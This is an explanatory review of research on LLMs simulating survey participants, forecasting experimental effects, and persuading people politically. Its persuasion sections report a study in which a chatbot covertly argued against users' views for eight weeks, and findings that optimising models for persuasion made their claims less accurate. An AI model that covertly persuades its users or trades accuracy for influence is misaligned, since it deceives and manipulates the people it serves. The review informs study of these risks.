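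Li and Ji tested three language models on data from a climate experiment with 11 interventions and 59,508 participants in 62 countries. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulated each participant from that person's profile and predicted their belief in climate change, support for climate policy and pro-environmental action, all on 100-point scales. Li and Ji compared these predictions with those of two regression models trained on human data.

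| Average error, in points | LLMs | Regression models |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Treatment effects | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The LLMs' answers were nearly as realistic as those of the regressions, but their errors on treatment effects were 2.1 times as large. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

Prompts that made the models' answers more realistic sometimes made their estimates of treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji chose between prompts using only participants who had seen no intervention, as a practitioner would have to. The prompt that gave the most realistic answers, which included examples from similar respondents, increased the error on treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's estimates of action, the error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. A prompt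 that asked the models to reason from a theory of values and norms reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but a practitioner would have had no consistent reason to choose it.

Action was the hardest outcome to predict. GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers overstated how closely people's actions follow their belief in climate change. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the human participants, but 0.39 in the simulated answers with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the theory-based one.

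The main criticism largely doesn't apply to the *Nature* study, because the team compared predicted effects with measured effects rather than relying on realistic answers. Its main test also used a stronger model, on Americans only, and Li and Ji's regressions had the advantage of human data. But the public demo that Hewitt and colleagues released with the working paper runs on GPT-4o-mini, one of the three models Li and Ji tested, to save money. Good results on US survey experiments are also weak evidence of what people will do, or of how well the method works in other countries. Bickley notes that even within the United States, the team found some differences in accuracy that favored white and Republican samples.

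Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports that "digital twins", which imitate specific individuals, do not yet reproduce those individuals' views. Predictions of average effects could still be accurate, since errors about individuals can cancel out.

### Uses and misuse

Hewitt told HAI in July 2025 that simulations were already useful for designing studies. Before testing a way to change climate attitudes or increase trust in vaccines, Hewitt would "definitely first simulate that experiment in an LLM" and use the results to supplement intuition. In Hewitt's view, trust in the model matters less if the model only helps to choose experimental conditions or question wording.

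Hewitt saw a danger in replacing human experiments with simulations, or in using simulations in ways that nobody had properly validated. Users need to know whether their case is similar enough to the ones researchers have tested the model on, and Hewitt thought they usually couldn't be confident of that. Hewitt also wanted better estimates of uncertainty, because without them people might trust some predictions too much and others too little.

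For the *Nature* article, the team surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks. It also used the archives to assess applications such as pilot testing, choosing between interventions and identifying results that need replication. One test of misuse, Bickley reports, was whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to make people less willing to get a Covid vaccine. A model that refuses to write such content could still help someone to pick the most harmful posts from an existing set. (How persuasive AI systems are when they write the messages themselves is the subject of Hewitt's other recent work.)

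Miller also describes a method that David Broska, a sociology doctoral student at Stanford, has developed for using simulations without having to trust them. Researchers run the same experiment on a small number of people and on an LLM, and use the human results to correct the simulated ones. For example, if the LLM predicts an effect of 4.2 points for a group in which the real effect was 2.1, its prediction is 2.1 points too high. If it then predicts 4.0 for a much larger simulated sample, the corrected estimate is 1.9. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* likewise describes simulated replacements for participants as unreliable, and focuses on predictions that researchers use alongside human data.

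### Newer models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so it is now an old model, and the choice of model can make a big difference. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts for one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between the forecasts and the actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for a group of 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

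Hewitt told HAI that newer models are harder to vet because they have trained on more recent studies and can sometimes search the web. Researchers might need an archive of unpublished studies that have never been online. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) instead used papers whose results came out after the models' training cutoffs and gave the models no web access. The models read the plan for a study, usually a randomized trial, and forecast its effects directly instead of simulating participants.

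The table shows the results for 862 forecasts from 21 papers released since May 2026. Errors are in squared standard deviations, and each paper has equal weight.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Reduction compared with always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 | – |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 44% |
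| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 47% |

These models did much better than GPT-4's 10% without any rescaling, although the experiments and method also differed. Their predictions were also closer to the right scale. When Opus 4.8, Fable 5 or Astra forecast an effect one point higher, the real effect was on average 0.86 to 0.90 points higher. That figure would be 0.5 if the predictions were twice as large as the real effects.

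Vivalt also asked the models for the kind of uncertainty estimate that Hewitt had called for. Each model gave ranges that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. GPT-5.1's ranges contained it only 65% of the time, while the other five models' ranges did so between 75% and 83% of the time. The sample favors studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast. The main analysis includes only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions that Vivalt extracted from the plans, and most of the others had no clear match among the published results.

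It is less clear whether simulated participants have improved. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate about 4,000 Americans from an experiment in which some people learned that 79% of Americans think people in the country should try to fight global warming. This raised beliefs about how widely others support climate action by 0.351 standard deviations among the real participants, but by only 0.065 among the simulated ones. GPT-4's estimated effects had been too large, so the correction that improved them would have made Sonnet's underestimate worse. Shao and colleagues emphasized this outcome after seeing the results, but the other four models that answered the same questions also fell short of the human effect.

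Researchers have also trained models specifically for the task. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's answers matched the human distributions 36% better in studies it had not seen, but Li and Ji found that this kind of realism is a poor guide to treatment effects. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) report that their model, Chiron, reduces the error in estimated effect sizes by 82% to 94%. Some of that reduction could come from learning the right scale, since rescaling alone cut GPT-4's squared error by 62% in the reanalysis by Shao and colleagues.

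## Experiments on persuasion by AI systems, 2024 to 2026

LLMs can predict how people will respond to a message, and they can also write the message or argue with people directly. Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg have studied how well LLMs persuade people in these two ways. Hackenburg is a computational social scientist who leads research on AI persuasion at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. He is also completing a doctorate at Oxford, according to Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*. Tappin, Hewitt's co-author on research into political ads, worked on all three of Hewitt and Hackenburg's main papers.

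### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. *Science* published the paper in December 2025, and Hewitt is the third of its ten authors.

Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an LLM instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. As in the ad experiments, the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, not the share of people who change sides.

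Participants could leave after two turns without losing pay, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The team then compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
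|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, mostly closed commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training on successful past conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personalization | 0.43 |

Post-training is further training that shapes a language model's behavior after it has learned to predict text. The most successful kind in this study used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. The team trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the system sent the one with the highest score. Campaigns similarly make several ads and run the best, but they test the ads on people instead of relying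 on a model's predictions.

The team puts the largest gain in persuasiveness from post-training at 51%. Post-training raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, by about that much, from roughly six points to nine. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method improved commercial models much less, perhaps because their drafts are so similar that the reward model has little to choose from.

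Developers' ordinary post-training can affect a model's persuasiveness as much as a large increase in scale. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were the same size. The team estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. Scale had a clear effect when the team gave every model the same post-training, but not among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways.

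The team tried three kinds of personalization, and none increased persuasion by more than a point. The models received people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. The 70% gain in the earlier microtargeting study came from using test results to choose between finished ads. A chatbot also receives what a person writes during the conversation, so a profile may add little.

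### Information and accuracy

The LLM received one of eight prompts at random in each conversation. The simplest was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and it had an effect of 8.34 points. The prompt to emphasize facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60 points, 27% more. Moral reframing, which had given mixed results in Hewitt's thesis, did significantly worse than the simplest prompt. So did deep canvassing, a technique that relies on listening and personal stories.

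Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in the conversations. Prompts that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, with an average correlation of 0.76, although the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. Each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

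The reward model raised the open models' effect by 2.32 points. It added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for only about 0.35 points of that increase, so it was probably also selecting for something other than the number of claims.

The team checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. Accuracy may have fallen because models pushed to produce more factual claims ran out of true ones, so the finding doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones.

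### Against human persuaders

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), with Hewitt as 20th of 40 authors, compared LLMs with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. Their study, now titled *When large language models are more persuasive than incentivized humans, and why*, found that an LLM was more persuasive than the human persuaders, who were not experts.

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), released in June 2026, reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI model. Hewitt, the third of eight authors, contributed to the design and statistical methods, while Hackenburg designed and ran the studies.

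Three of the experiments measured attitudes on ten UK policy questions. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

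The tournament started with 1,154 people and ran for four rounds. The canvassers, from a UK fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The best human persuader, a debater who had received coaching, had an estimated effect four points below the AI average.

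For the coaching, 43 debaters came back and spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practice against it, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant. Their gap to the AI fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (These figures compare them with the AI models in the same experiment, whereas the table uses AI's average over three.)

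The gap closed only when the team held the AI models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The models had been writing 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the models tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. People's ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell almost twice as far as their ratings of how well it understood them.

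Some of the difference in speed came from the experiment's rules. Nobody could paste in text, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaigner who could paste from a file of prepared answers would be faster.

Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

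Two other studies help test this explanation. *Just the Facts* (2026) used AI conversations to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. An AI that had to argue without evidence was clearly less effective than any other version. Asking the AI to be concise halved its word count and removed about a third of its claims, but made no detectable difference to its effectiveness. Evidence seems to matter a great deal, though adding more may matter less once there is enough.

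*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an apparent counterexample from an experiment with 5,267 people, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot wrote only 281 words in a typical conversation, fewer than the AI models in the 2026 experiments wrote in a single reply. If AI models persuade by supplying a lot of information, this one had little chance to do so.

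### Petitions and donations

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to do things that take more effort than changing an answer on an opinion scale, such as signing a real petition with their name and email address or giving money to the organization behind it. Hewitt was the second of five authors. The conversations had sizable effects on what people did, but effects on attitudes poorly predicted effects on actions. Dense information, which worked very well for changing opinions, was less effective at getting people to act.

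The team used this result in the fourth experiment of the June 2026 study, in which Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The team instructed Claude to explain what an individual donation achieves, an approach that had worked in the petition study. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

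Compared with a neutral chat, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The first version of the paper describes Claude as nearly three times as effective, but these figures are from the revised version and give a ratio slightly above three. The ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. It also compares increases, not total donations. For example, if people gave 40 pence after a neutral chat, they would give about 61 pence after talking to Claude, only 1.3 times the 47 pence they would give after talking to a canvasser.

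The result is good evidence against the idea that participants just tell researchers what they want to hear, since agreeing with the AI now cost them money. It also extends the AI's lead from opinions to actions. But the money was a small bonus the researchers had just given them, and the canvassers were texting strangers who had signed up for a paid study. The experiment does not test whether an AI could get the attention of a passerby on the street, which is a large part of a canvasser's job.

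### People who have not agreed to listen

The persuasive effects found in all of these experiments may not carry over to everyday life, where people can choose not to engage. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that the best models out-argue people but says they "can't make you listen". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also argues that it may be harder to turn this ability into real influence. The researchers largely agree with this caution. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* notes that people may be unwilling to have long, effortful political conversations, and the 2026 paper describes its own conditions as hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

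AI persuasion could reach far fewer people outside experiments. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* news feature, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI outside an experiment. If a conversation moved each of those 73 by 12.9 points, about the average in the 2026 experiments, the average shift among all 8,000 would be 0.12 points. An ad with a one-point effect would produce the same average shift by reaching 12% of them.

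A chatbot that people already use for other things would not need to recruit an audience. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether such a chatbot could persuade its users in a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

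Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a policy question with two possible answers. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

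This is the most direct evidence so far on the dispute, and it partly supports both sides. Talking about politics with an AI changes minds, as Hackenburg and colleagues had found, but a chatbot that argues only when the subject comes up changes them very little. The difference may arise because a single economic policy seldom comes up in everyday use, so most people heard few arguments about it. If so, the effect could be larger for subjects that people often ask chatbots about, such as the candidates in the weeks before an election. Secrecy is probably not the reason, since *Just the Facts* found that telling people about the AI's aim did not detectably weaken its effect.

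Tadepalli also argues that if AI were that persuasive in practice, its effects should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. This argument is weaker evidence than the field experiment. In October 2026, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that American campaigns were still experimenting with AI text messages and only sometimes used them to persuade. An effect of about a point would also be hard to detect in an election result.

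In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

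### Who would benefit

The 2026 paper considers who would gain if these effects carried over to real campaigns. Rich organizations might get the best systems first, or power might pass to the companies that build the models and decide which positions they will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. The 2025 results partly support this last possibility, since a reward model made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one. But they also mean that a company's safeguards on its own models would not stop someone from training an open model to mislead people.

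The authors reached these conclusions jointly, and Hewitt does not appear to have published an individual view on AI risk. Hewitt's profile at the Stanford Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society lists AI safety among the applications of the research but gives no estimate of how serious the risks are.
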